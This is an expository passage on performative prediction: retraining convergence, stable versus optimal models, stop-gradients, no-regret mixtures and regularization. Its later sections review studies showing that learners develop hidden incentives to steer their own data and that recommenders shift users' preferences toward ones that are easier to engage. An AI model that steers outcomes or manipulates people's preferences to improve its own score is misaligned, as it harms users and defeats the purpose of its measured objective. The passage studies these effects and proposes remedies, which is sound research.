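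Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. Taking a single gradient descent step in each round, instead of fully refitting the model, gave the same pattern more slowly. Only one setting, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition for full retraining. No setting met the corresponding condition for gradient descent, but it still converged for small ε, so the conditions were stricter than necessary in this simulation. The researchers used a formula in which the applicants' behaviour changes smoothly with the model, so the simulation tests the mathematics but provides no evidence about how real applicants respond.

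### Updating after every case

Many online systems do not fit a whole new model each time. They use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each new case or small batch. On live data the rule is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ∇ℓ(zₖ; θₖ), with zₖ drawn from D(θₖ),

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss for that case and ηₖ sets the size of the step. Since the data always come from the current model, one might expect this procedure to minimize the deployed loss. But each update treats the outcome as a constant, as offline training does. This treatment, called a stop-gradient, leaves out the effect that a change in θ would have on later borrowers.

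In the coin example, such updates lead θ to its stable value, 0.25, and keep it nearby. At that value, the forecast for a borrower with a poor record is 75%. If η = 0.1, a default raises θ by 0.05 and a repayment lowers it by 0.15. Three in four of these borrowers default, so the changes cancel on average. The deployed loss has a slope of −0.1 at θ = 0.25, so a slightly larger θ would lower it, but this slope comes entirely from the change in borrowers' behaviour, which the updates do not account for. The performative optimum, the model with the lowest deployed loss, has θ = 1/3.

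Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general argument, which they credit to Drusvyatskiy and Xiao. Gradient descent would converge to the stable model if the data always came from the distribution that model produces, because the slope towards it is at least γ times the remaining distance. Live data change the slope by at most εβ times the same distance. This error vanishes as the model approaches stability, and it is too small to reverse the direction if ε is below γ/β.

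Random variation between cases slows this process but need not prevent it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that a learner converges even if it releases a new model after every case. Its expected squared distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, which is the usual rate for fixed data. They also analysed a slower schedule, in which the learner processes many cases before each release. In their experiments, immediate release generally worked better when the model's influence was weak, and the slower schedule when it was strong. If ε is at or above γ/β, gradient descent can fail to converge whatever step sizes the developer chooses.

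These results do not apply directly to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that the results for such losses guarantee only a model near which the slope of the loss is small. Further training on the same data would barely change such a model, but a model with very different parameters might fit those data much better.

### Finding one stable model can be intractable

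A stable model can exist even when retraining fails to converge. Perdomo and colleagues showed that at least one exists whenever the parameters are bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite, even if it is large. However, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that there is probably no method, retraining or otherwise, that can find a stable model efficiently in general.

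The difficulty of finding an approximately stable model depends on ρ = εβ/γ, the factor in the convergence theorem. If ρ is even slightly above 1, the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. The closer ρ is to 1, the more precise the answer must be for the problem to be hard. For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases exist with ρ at about 1.07.

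The proof shows that other hard problems can be written as retraining problems. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the parameters x and an outcome z, and that using x produces the outcome g(x). Retraining then replaces x with g(x), so a stable model is a fixed point of g. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let g move x a small fraction of the way towards T(x). Then g has the same fixed points as T, but it changes x so little that ρ is barely above 1. The problem remains hard even if g is just a linear function plus a constant.

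PPAD-completeness makes an efficient method unlikely but doesn't rule one out, so Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that relies on no unproved assumption. If a method's only information is what retraining produces from each model it tries, it may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They also give an efficient algorithm for values of ρ at 1 or very slightly above. The algorithm also helps just below 1, where ordinary retraining converges slowly. Ordinary retraining needs about ten times as many rounds at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0.9.

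These are worst cases, constructed to be difficult. A bank whose model has one parameter can find its stable model by trying a few values, and people's responses may have structure that makes larger problems easier too. For the standard model of applicants who adapt their features to a published classifier, how hard it is to find a stable model is unknown, but Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier than in the worst cases.

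### Stability from a random mixture of models

A developer can avoid the problem by drawing a model at random from a list for each forecast. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a bank that does this, with borrowers who respond to the forecast they receive. This mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

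Any learner with low regret generates such a mixture. If zₜ is the case that occurred in round t, the regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A learner is no-regret if its Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the data. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a bank saves the T models such a learner used and draws from them with equal probability, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the randomness in the data. This holds for every distribution map, including those where predictions influence outcomes strongly and those where the influence changes abruptly at a threshold. They stress that such thresholds are common in medicine and education, where professionals intervene when a risk score crosses a cutoff, and that nearly all earlier guarantees excluded them.

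The proof is short. Pick any fixed model θ* as a rival. In round t, the learner's expected disadvantage against it is

E[ℓ(Z; θₜ) − ℓ(Z; θ*)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The learner sees only one case, zₜ, so the observed difference in loss may be above or below this expectation. But the learner chooses θₜ before zₜ is drawn, so the error averages zero given everything that happened earlier. Over T rounds the errors cancel in expectation, leaving the average observed disadvantage, which is at most Regret(T)/T by definition. This argument doesn't require D to be continuous or the influence to be weak. The regret bound applies here because it holds even against an adversary who chooses each case after seeing the learner's model.

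Low regret is enough to establish stability, because both compare models on the data that the current model or mixture has produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari had objected to regret because deploying the alternatives would have changed that data. Their objection is sound if the aim is low loss after deployment, but not if the aim is stability.

A stable mixture can be much weaker than a stable model, as the school example shows. Suppose the school retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones. Its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2. In the long run half the students graduate, and no single forecast for everyone would have a lower average loss on these outcomes. Yet the forecasts are wrong for every student, because each outcome is certain once the forecast is known. A forecast just below 1/2 triggers help and leads to graduation, while a forecast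 of exactly 1/2 does not.

Retraining on all past data is a standard no-regret method called follow-the-leader. Farina and Perdomo show that for a γ-strongly convex loss whose slope never exceeds G, its mixture after T rounds is stable to within (G²/2γ)(ln T + 1)/T. In the coin example, with forecasts between 0 and 1, G²/2γ equals 1. After 1,000 loans, with retraining after each, no single model could beat the mixture by more than about 0.008 in expected squared loss on the mixture's data. Gradient descent has a similar guarantee for strongly convex losses. For losses that are merely convex, its bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T. These guarantees apply to the whole mixture, so a company that keeps only its latest model, as most would, cannot rely on them.

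The same argument works for several organisations that influence one another's data. Earlier work required the square root of the sum of their squared ρ values to be below 1. Nine banks with ρ = 0.4 each would fail this test, since √9 × 0.4 = 1.2. The new theorem requires only that each bank has low regret on its own data. The argument also allows outcomes to depend on every model used so far, a dependence the distribution map leaves out. In that case it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on average over the sequence of data that occurred.

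Follow-the-leader may still require more model releases than a developer can make. In the coin example, its bound requires about 10,000 releases to guarantee a tolerance of 0.001, while a large platform might manage a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo's second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), gives an algorithm that repeatedly cuts the range of candidate parameters. For d parameters and a convex loss, it finds a stable mixture after roughly d × ln(1/tolerance) releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors, again for any distribution map. For the coin, ln(1/0.001) is about 7. The paper also proves that when the tolerance is small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

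Their second result applies when the loss and the distribution map meet the older smoothness and convexity conditions and ρ is at most 1. The bank can then average the parameters of the algorithm's mixture to get a single model that is stable to the same tolerance. This works even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining may cycle.

### Strong influence and regularization

Hardt's alternative keeps a single model but makes stronger assumptions about how people respond. In his watch-time example, the average time visitors spend on a video is αf* + βf, where f* is a stable signal, such as the video's quality, f is the platform's prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects. (This β measures influence, like the coin's ε, not smoothness.) The platform retrains with the squared loss plus a penalty, δf², on large predictions. Developers normally use such penalties, known as regularization,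 to stop a model from memorising its training data.

For a video with average watch time m, the prediction that minimizes the loss plus the penalty is m/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore follows the recursion

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and retraining converges to it from every starting point if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Although the platform cannot choose β, it can always guarantee convergence by choosing a large enough δ.

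Suppose the quality of video A accounts for one minute of watch time and that of video B for two, and β is 1.5. The platform starts with the wrong ranking, predicting four minutes for A and none for B. Without a penalty, its predictions for A grow to 7, 11.5 and 18.25 minutes and those for B to 2, 5 and 9.5, so A's lead widens every round. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions for A fall to 3.5, 3.13, 2.84 and 2.63, while those for B rise to 1, 1.75, 2.31 and 2.73. B overtakes A in the fourth round, and the predictions settle at two minutes for A and four for B.

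The ranking is now right, but the penalty shrinks every prediction, so the predicted watch times are half the actual ones. People watch A for four minutes and B for eight. This is harmless if the platform needs only a ranking, but it would be a serious fault in a credit model. If the bank applied the same penalty to θ, its predicted default rate for borrowers with a poor record would settle at 61%, while 72% of them would default. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that increasing regularization to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful stable models.

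Hardt shows that a developer can sometimes undo the distortion. Two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the strength of the influence. In the coin example, θ rises by 0.2 in the first round and 0.04 in the second. The ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.2, is ε, and the bank can go directly to 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The ratio would be noisy with small samples and misleading if the outcomes were also changing for other reasons. The method also doesn't help the platform. With β = 1.5, the stable predictions without a penalty are −2 minutes for A and −4 for B, which satisfy the equation but are impossible as watch times. With β = 1, no stable prediction exists.

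If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the proportions of the stable signal for any positive influence, unless they start exactly opposite to that signal. If 90% of the response comes from the platform's display and 10% from quality, the bound on the remaining error shrinks by at least 10% per round, so it falls to a tenth of its initial value in about 22 rounds.

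These results assume a stable, nonzero signal, a response that follows the linear formula, and a model flexible enough to make the best prediction for each video. Every video must also keep some chance of appearing, however low its ranking. Related versions cover other losses, including the logistic loss with a linear formula for the log-odds. The ranking depends most on the assumption that the influence is equally strong for all videos. If β is 1.5 for A but zero for B, which people seek out wherever the platform puts it, the same penalty leads to predictions of two minutes for A and one for B. Retraining still converges, but it ranks A, the worse video, first.

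### What stability does not promise

The convergence theorem guarantees a unique stable model only when the model's influence is weak. When it is stronger, there may be several stable models, and the one that retraining reaches can depend on the initial model. Suppose a public forecast that a share P of a bank's depositors will flee causes a share 3P² − 2P³ to flee. Retraining lowers an initial forecast of 40% to 35%, then 28%, and eventually toward zero. It raises an initial forecast of 60% to 65%, then 72%, and eventually toward 100%. Both limits are stable because the share of depositors who flee matches the forecast.

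Test data can also give a false impression of stability. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a navigation company that tries out a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. Both groups react to the forecasts, but they may react differently. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions come true, while the wider population's reactions make them wrong. The paper's bounds on the resulting error become looser as more people respond, so developers can learn less reliably from a sample when the model changes behaviour more. The paper illustrates this with German records on assigning job seekers to training programmes.

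Even a unique stable model may be bad for the people it describes. At the bank's stable point, 75% of borrowers with a poor record default, compared with 70% when the bank forecast the same risk for everyone. The forecasts are accurate, so the bank sees nothing in the data that would make it reconsider its terms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

Stability also doesn't ensure a low deployed loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the coin, this bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound is large when the influence is strong. Farina and Perdomo note that in some cases stable models have the highest possible deployed loss.

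A variation on the coin example has this property. Suppose the credit record is meaningless (μ = 0) but the influence is strong (ε = 0.8), and the bank begins with θ = 0.5. It forecasts certain default for borrowers with a poor record and certain repayment for the others. 90% of the first group and 10% of the second default, so the deployed loss is 0.10. Retraining converges because ε is below 1, reducing θ to 0.4, then 0.32, and eventually to zero, while the deployed loss rises to 0.154, 0.189 and finally 0.25. The bank ends up forecasting 50% for everyone, which is the only stable model and the one with the highest deployed loss. Borrowers with a poor record are better off, because they no longer pay more because of a meaningless record. Each retrained model had a lower loss than its predecessor on the data available at the time, so the bank would notice the increase only if it compared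 the models' losses after deployment.

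## Selecting models by their results after deployment

Suppose the bank makes that comparison in the original example, with μ = ε = 0.2, after retraining has settled at θ = 0.25. It randomly assigns half of its new borrowers to get terms based on the current model. The other half get terms based on a variant with θ = 0.3, which forecasts an 80% risk of default for borrowers with a poor record instead of 75%. When the loans end, the current model's average loss is 0.1875 and the variant's is 0.184, so the bank adopts the variant.

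However, the variant's forecasts are less accurate. Of its borrowers with a poor record, 76% defaulted, fewer than it forecast, while the current model's forecast of 75% matched the actual rate. The variant had the lower loss because its forecasts led to loan terms that made its borrowers easier to predict. If the bank had scored both models on loans made under the current one, as retraining does, the variant would have had the higher loss, at 0.19 compared with 0.1875.

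The gap of 0.0035 is small compared with the random variation between loans. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 37,000 loans per model. A small bank would probably never detect it, but a large platform easily could.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let p(z; θ) be the probability of case z when the model with parameters θ is in use. The deployed loss is then

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz.

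Both factors contain θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Because ∇p equals p∇log p, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, can write both terms as averages over the data that the model produces:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(Z; θ)] + E[ℓ(Z; θ) ∇log p(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The first term is the slope of the loss on the current data. The second multiplies the loss on each case by the rate at which that kind of case becomes more or less common as θ changes. This term is negative when increasing θ makes high-loss cases rarer.

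In the coin example, the first term is 1.6θ − 0.4 and the second is −0.4θ. At the stable value, θ = 0.25, the first term is zero. To calculate the second, take a borrower with a poor record, who defaults with probability 0.75. A default costs the model 0.0625 and a repayment costs it 0.5625. Since ε = 0.2, the derivative of log p is 0.2/0.75 = 0.267 for a default and −0.2/0.25 = −0.8 for a repayment. The average is therefore

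0.75 × 0.0625 × 0.267 + 0.25 × 0.5625 × (−0.8) = −0.1.

This model assigns a low probability to repayments, so its loss is high when they occur. A higher θ would make repayments rarer and so reduce the average loss. This effect produces the slope of −0.1 that updating after every case did not follow.

Stochastic gradient descent on live data estimates only the first term because it takes the gradient of the score for each observed outcome and then averages, as Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Finding the model with the lowest deployed loss requires averaging first and then taking the gradient. Machine learning software has a function, called "stop_gradient" or "detach", that passes a number through unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. Training on live outcomes has the same effect without a call to this function, because the outcomes arrive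 as plain numbers, with no formula connecting them to θ.

### The model with the lowest deployed loss

For the coin, the deployed loss works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Perdomo and colleagues calculate that its minimum, the performative optimum, is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 1/3 here. The table compares this optimum with the models that offline training and retraining produce, and again splits the loss into parts due to unavoidable uncertainty and inaccurate forecasts. The forecasts and default rates shown are for borrowers with a poor record.

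| Model | θ | Forecast | Default rate | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from inaccuracy | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained offline at θ = 0 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is overconfident by almost seven percentage points. Compared with the stable model, it loses 0.0044 through inaccuracy but gains 0.0086 because its borrowers have become more predictable. Some exaggeration improves the score whenever forecasts influence outcomes in this way. The gain from predictability is roughly proportional to the exaggeration, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error and so is tiny when the exaggeration is small.

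Stronger influence makes the distortion worse. With ε = 0.3, the optimal model forecasts certain default for borrowers with a poor record, although only 85% of them default. A self-defeating effect (ε = −0.2) reverses the distortion. More extreme forecasts then make these borrowers less predictable, so the optimal model forecasts a 64% chance of default although 67% of them default.

### Which procedures follow both terms

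The bank found a better-scoring model by trying two models and scoring each on the outcomes that followed from using it. It did this without knowing the formula for the second term, or that the term existed. If it repeated the trial, each time testing variants 0.05 above and below the current θ, it would move from 0.25 to 0.3, then to 0.35, and stop there, close to the optimum.

Any procedure that tries alternatives and scores them on their own consequences can push a model toward the performative optimum. Policy gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, vary a system's outputs at random and make the ones that scored well more likely. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a forecaster trained this way would move toward the performative optimum, as would one that learned a table of each forecast's average score (a Q-function) and chose the forecast with the best average. They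 also warn that hyperparameter search, in which developers try different settings of a learning algorithm, favours algorithms that lack a stop-gradient if it ranks the settings by the loss accumulated during live use. Evolutionary search can have the same effect, as can a product team that keeps whichever version has the best live metrics, such as users' reactions to a chatbot.

Whether selection rewards steering depends largely on whether the trial separates the effects of each model. In the lending example it does, because each borrower reacts to a single forecast. Drivers assigned to two competing navigation models share the same roads, so both models face the traffic they jointly produce, and neither gains much advantage over the other by changing it. For selection to reward steering, the company would have to use each model in a different city, or in different weeks in the same city,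 and compare the results.

### Algorithms that estimate the second term

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduced performative gradient descent, which is designed to find the performative optimum by estimating both terms of the gradient. It assumes that the data follow a distribution of a known form, such as a bell curve, with a mean that depends on θ in an unknown way. After each deployment, the algorithm estimates the mean from the new data. It then compares recent deployments to estimate how fast the mean changes with θ, and uses that rate to calculate the second term.

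The bank could do something similar after its first two deployments, which are enough to calculate ε. At θ = 0.2, both terms equal −0.08, so including the second term doubles the slope.

Izzo and colleagues tested performative gradient descent on artificial data. In one experiment, a seller set the prices of five goods, each between 0 and 5, and average demand fell as prices rose. Full retraining kept every price at 5 because it treats demand as fixed, so raising a price always appears to increase revenue. Performative gradient descent found the prices that maximized revenue. In a simulation of spammers adapting to a filter, performative gradient descent had a deployed loss about 9% lower than that of gradient descent with only the first term. In a regression problem where the stable model was far from the optimum, its loss was less than a tenth as large.

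The method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be used in this form for large neural networks. The proof of convergence covers a one-parameter model and assumes that the deployed loss is convex. Later work relaxes other assumptions. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), by the same three researchers, deals with populations that take time to adapt. Fybish and Susnjak list further methods that build on the original, including one for federated learning, in which many organisations or devices train a model jointly. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the theory to a wider range of distributions. It guarantees that the estimated slope becomes small on average, which can also happen at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

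Local minima matter because the deployed loss may not be convex even when the loss is. The convergence theorem for retraining requires the sensitivity ε to be below γ/β. Miller and colleagues showed that, under an additional condition on the distribution map, the deployed loss is guaranteed to be convex only if ε is at most half that value. For the coin, the threshold is 1/2 for convexity and 1 for convergence. The meaningless credit record, for which retraining led to the worst model, had an ε of 0.8, between the two. For some kinds of influence, the deployed loss is convex however strong the effect, as when an election forecast shifts the expected margin by an amount proportional to the model's parameters.

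Their own algorithm has two stages. In the first, the developer deploys randomly chosen models and uses linear regression to estimate how the data shift with the parameters. In the second, the developer simulates the data each candidate model would produce and picks the model with the lowest simulated loss. On Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulator, the algorithm needed a few thousand samples, while a method that only tried small random changes and tracked the loss had not fully converged after a million. The two-stage algorithm still worked when applicants responded very strongly, a case outside the theory, while gradient descent without the second term stopped improving after about 10,000 samples. The simulator suits the algorithm because the simulated applicants shift their features in exactly the linear way the first stage assumes. A real lender would also have to use random models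 to set real people's loan terms during the first stage.

A developer can instead learn how outcomes depend on individual forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this approach for cases where forecasts affect the outcome but not the person's features. The developer fits a model of the probability of each outcome given the features and the forecast, then calculates which forecast would give the lowest loss. The developer can later change the loss without collecting new data. A bank with such a model could calculate either the 83.3% forecast that minimizes squared loss or the 75% forecast that equals the resulting probability.

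Such a model is hard to learn from ordinary data. If the bank always forecasts 75% for a poor record, it cannot use its data to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that developers need to log the predictions and usually need some variation in them, for example from randomization. They also describe a trade-off in assuming a form for the distribution map. A wrong form causes an error that more data cannot remove, but when data are scarce it may still lead to a better model than a method that assumes almost nothing.

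### Regret against models nobody deployed

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, take the cautious route and assume only a limit on how fast the data can change with θ. Their measure of success is performative regret:

Reg(T) = Σ (E[PR(θₜ)] − min over θ of PR(θ)), summed over T deployments.

Performative regret evaluates each alternative model on the data that deploying it would have produced. The policy regret of Arora, Dekel and Tewari does the same, but performative regret assumes that the data depend only on the current model. Ordinary regret evaluates every alternative on the data actually observed. Treutlein and Hudson note that this amounts to a stop-gradient, which ignores the effect of predictions on the data. In their setting, a forecaster's average ordinary regret goes to zero if and only if its average prediction error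 does.

The bank's choice of model depends on which kind of regret it wants to minimize. If it keeps the stable model, its expected ordinary regret is zero because no other forecast fits those borrowers better, but its performative regret grows by 0.0042 each round. If it keeps the optimal model, its performative regret is zero, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.0044 each round because a forecast of 76.7% would have fitted its borrowers better than 83.3%. A bank can bring both to zero only if its forecasts have no influence.

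A learner has to explore to reduce performative regret, but Jagadeesan and colleagues show how to avoid much of the exploration. Data from one deployed model are enough to calculate every other model's loss on those data. The only unknown is how much the data would change if another model were deployed. Suppose the bank is using θ = 0.25 and is considering θ = −0.25, which reverses the scores. The reversed model's loss on current data would be 0.4375. If the bank knows that ε is at most 0.2, the default rate could change by at most 0.1, which would change this loss by at most 0.05. The reversed model's loss after deployment would therefore be at least 0.3875, more than twice the current model's, so the bank can reject it without deploying it.

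The algorithm repeats this elimination and deploys models that could still be optimal. Its regret after T deployments is at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and d measures how many dimensions the set of nearly optimal models has, which can be as many as the model has parameters. If influence vanishes, so does the second part. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly as d grows. With d = 10, halving the bound on average regret takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

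### When steering is worth having

Sometimes everyone wants a low deployed loss. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. Its warnings make its predictions false by preventing the collisions, which is the system's purpose. The seller in the pricing experiment also has good reason to allow for customers' reactions, since the objective is revenue and nobody relies on the price as a forecast.

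For forecasts about people, low loss can be a poor objective. Miller and colleagues give an example in which an outcome's average always equals the forecast, and its spread is proportional to the forecast. Every forecasting rule is then stable, and the one with the lowest loss predicts zero for everybody, which makes every outcome zero and every forecast perfect. They compare the forecast's effect on the outcome to telling students that they are unlikely to do well in an exam, which may discourage them from studying.

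One suggestion is to add a penalty for undesirable outcomes to the loss. Suppose half the bank's borrowers have a poor record and the bank counts each default among them as an extra loss of 2. The optimum falls from θ = 1/3 to 1/6, so the bank forecasts a 67% risk for this group, and 73% default. The penalty wouldn't affect retraining, which would return to θ = 0.25, because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast once the outcome is fixed. The penalized model is better for borrowers, but its forecasts are still inaccurate. They now understate the risk, because understating it prevents some defaults.

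The possible gain from steering also depends on how much the forecaster can influence outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change a firm could cause in its participants' data by changing its algorithm. The firm's gain over a model that simply fits current data is at most this power times a constant that depends on the loss. In one simple economic model, a monopolist has the most power, while two firms offering identical services have none.

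### Hidden incentives in small experiments

Izzo, Miller and Jagadeesan's teams all wanted to include the second term. Krueger and colleagues asked whether developers might include it by accident. They coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the data caused by a learning system's own outputs, and they distinguished several ideas about incentives that people tend to confuse. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the coin example, the incentive to exaggerate is present throughout, but it is hidden under gradient descent on live data and revealed by the bank's trials.

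A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity or training, so the failure is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code.

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. Each round, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the total squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss in that round. The variance of y₂ is 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ is exactly zero. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and reduces it by σ² in the next. If σ² is 1, doing so every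 round lowers the expected loss per round from 2 to about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a higher loss in one round to reduce its loss in the next.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

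Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers trained the agents to maximize only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating is a failure because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances.

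Plain gradient-based learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners now often failed the tests, especially with large populations and short intervals between selections.

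One cause is the longer horizon, since a learner that made a sacrifice early in the interval may be benefiting from it when selection takes place. To isolate this cause, the researchers replaced the selection step with a policy gradient method that maximized total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one round, so there had to be another cause. Krueger and colleagues proposed that it was the correlation between an agent's actions in successive rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which tends to give it a higher reward at the moment of selection. Copying the agents with the highest immediate reward can then favour cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the immediate reward.

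The same effect appeared without any selection between learners. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent took a random action 10% of the time and was again trained to maximize only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But once the estimate for defecting is higher and the agent starts defecting, each defection after the first follows another defection and earns −1/2. This lowers the estimate, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

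The Q-learning result is fragile. Three of the first five runs failed, but only ten of all 30 did. The agent failed only when it was given an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as though it had just cooperated. Without this start, it always learned to defect. The failures did persist, however, even in runs of 50,000 rounds.

### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and its predictions determine which article appears at the top. Showing an article to one type of user increases that type's interest in the topic. Users are also more likely to return the more the top article interests them. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning people's tastes, by changing them, or by driving away the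 users whose clicks are hard to predict.

The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders serving separate copies of the user population. With population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, accuracy rose faster. The user base and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one user type usually dominated.

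Faster learning could explain part of this, since a better recommender shows people more of what they already like. The researchers therefore compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than plain training below 60% accuracy and more above it. This supports their interpretation that stronger learners exploit the incentive, though only for this environment. Change was certain because the researchers had built it into the environment. The pattern also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each user type and on the user base changing faster than people's interests.

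One proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, the next learner gets the benefit, so the sacrifice becomes a disadvantage in selection. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, and it eliminated the Q-learning failures. The exception was small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

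In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The researchers thought the method was unsuited to this environment because the user populations diverge, so the best recommendations for one are wrong for the next.

Another limitation of context swapping is that it only removes the reward for influencing later cases. The bank's forecast influences the loan it is about. Even if the bank rotated its models between cities after every loan, the exaggerated forecast would still get credit for the default it helped to cause.

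### Recommenders that change preferences

In later simulations, recommenders with a longer horizon changed users' preferences more. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) showed that standard Q-learning can learn to recommend media that alters simulated users' preferences. Unlike Krueger's agent, this one was meant to pursue long-term reward, so its objective included the second term from the beginning.

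*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender trained to maximize immediate engagement with one trained to maximize long-term engagement. The simulated users' preferences shift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. The researchers then evaluated how engaging the chosen items would have been if users had kept their initial preferences, or if their preferences had changed as they do under random recommendations.

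| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by people's original preferences. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less, so hiding the incentive reduced the change without eliminating it. Similarly, the offline credit model influenced borrowers even though it wasn't rewarded for doing so.

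The third recommender's objective weighted all three columns equally. It lost about 30% of the engagement but did far better on the other two measures. Carroll and colleagues got similar results when they trained it on a model of users learned from recorded choices, without access to the users' true preferences. A company could therefore use this method to estimate a recommender's influence before releasing it. But the method needs an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences. The researchers designed the environment so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ. Penalizing all unfamiliar change can also discourage harmless change, such as developing a new interest.

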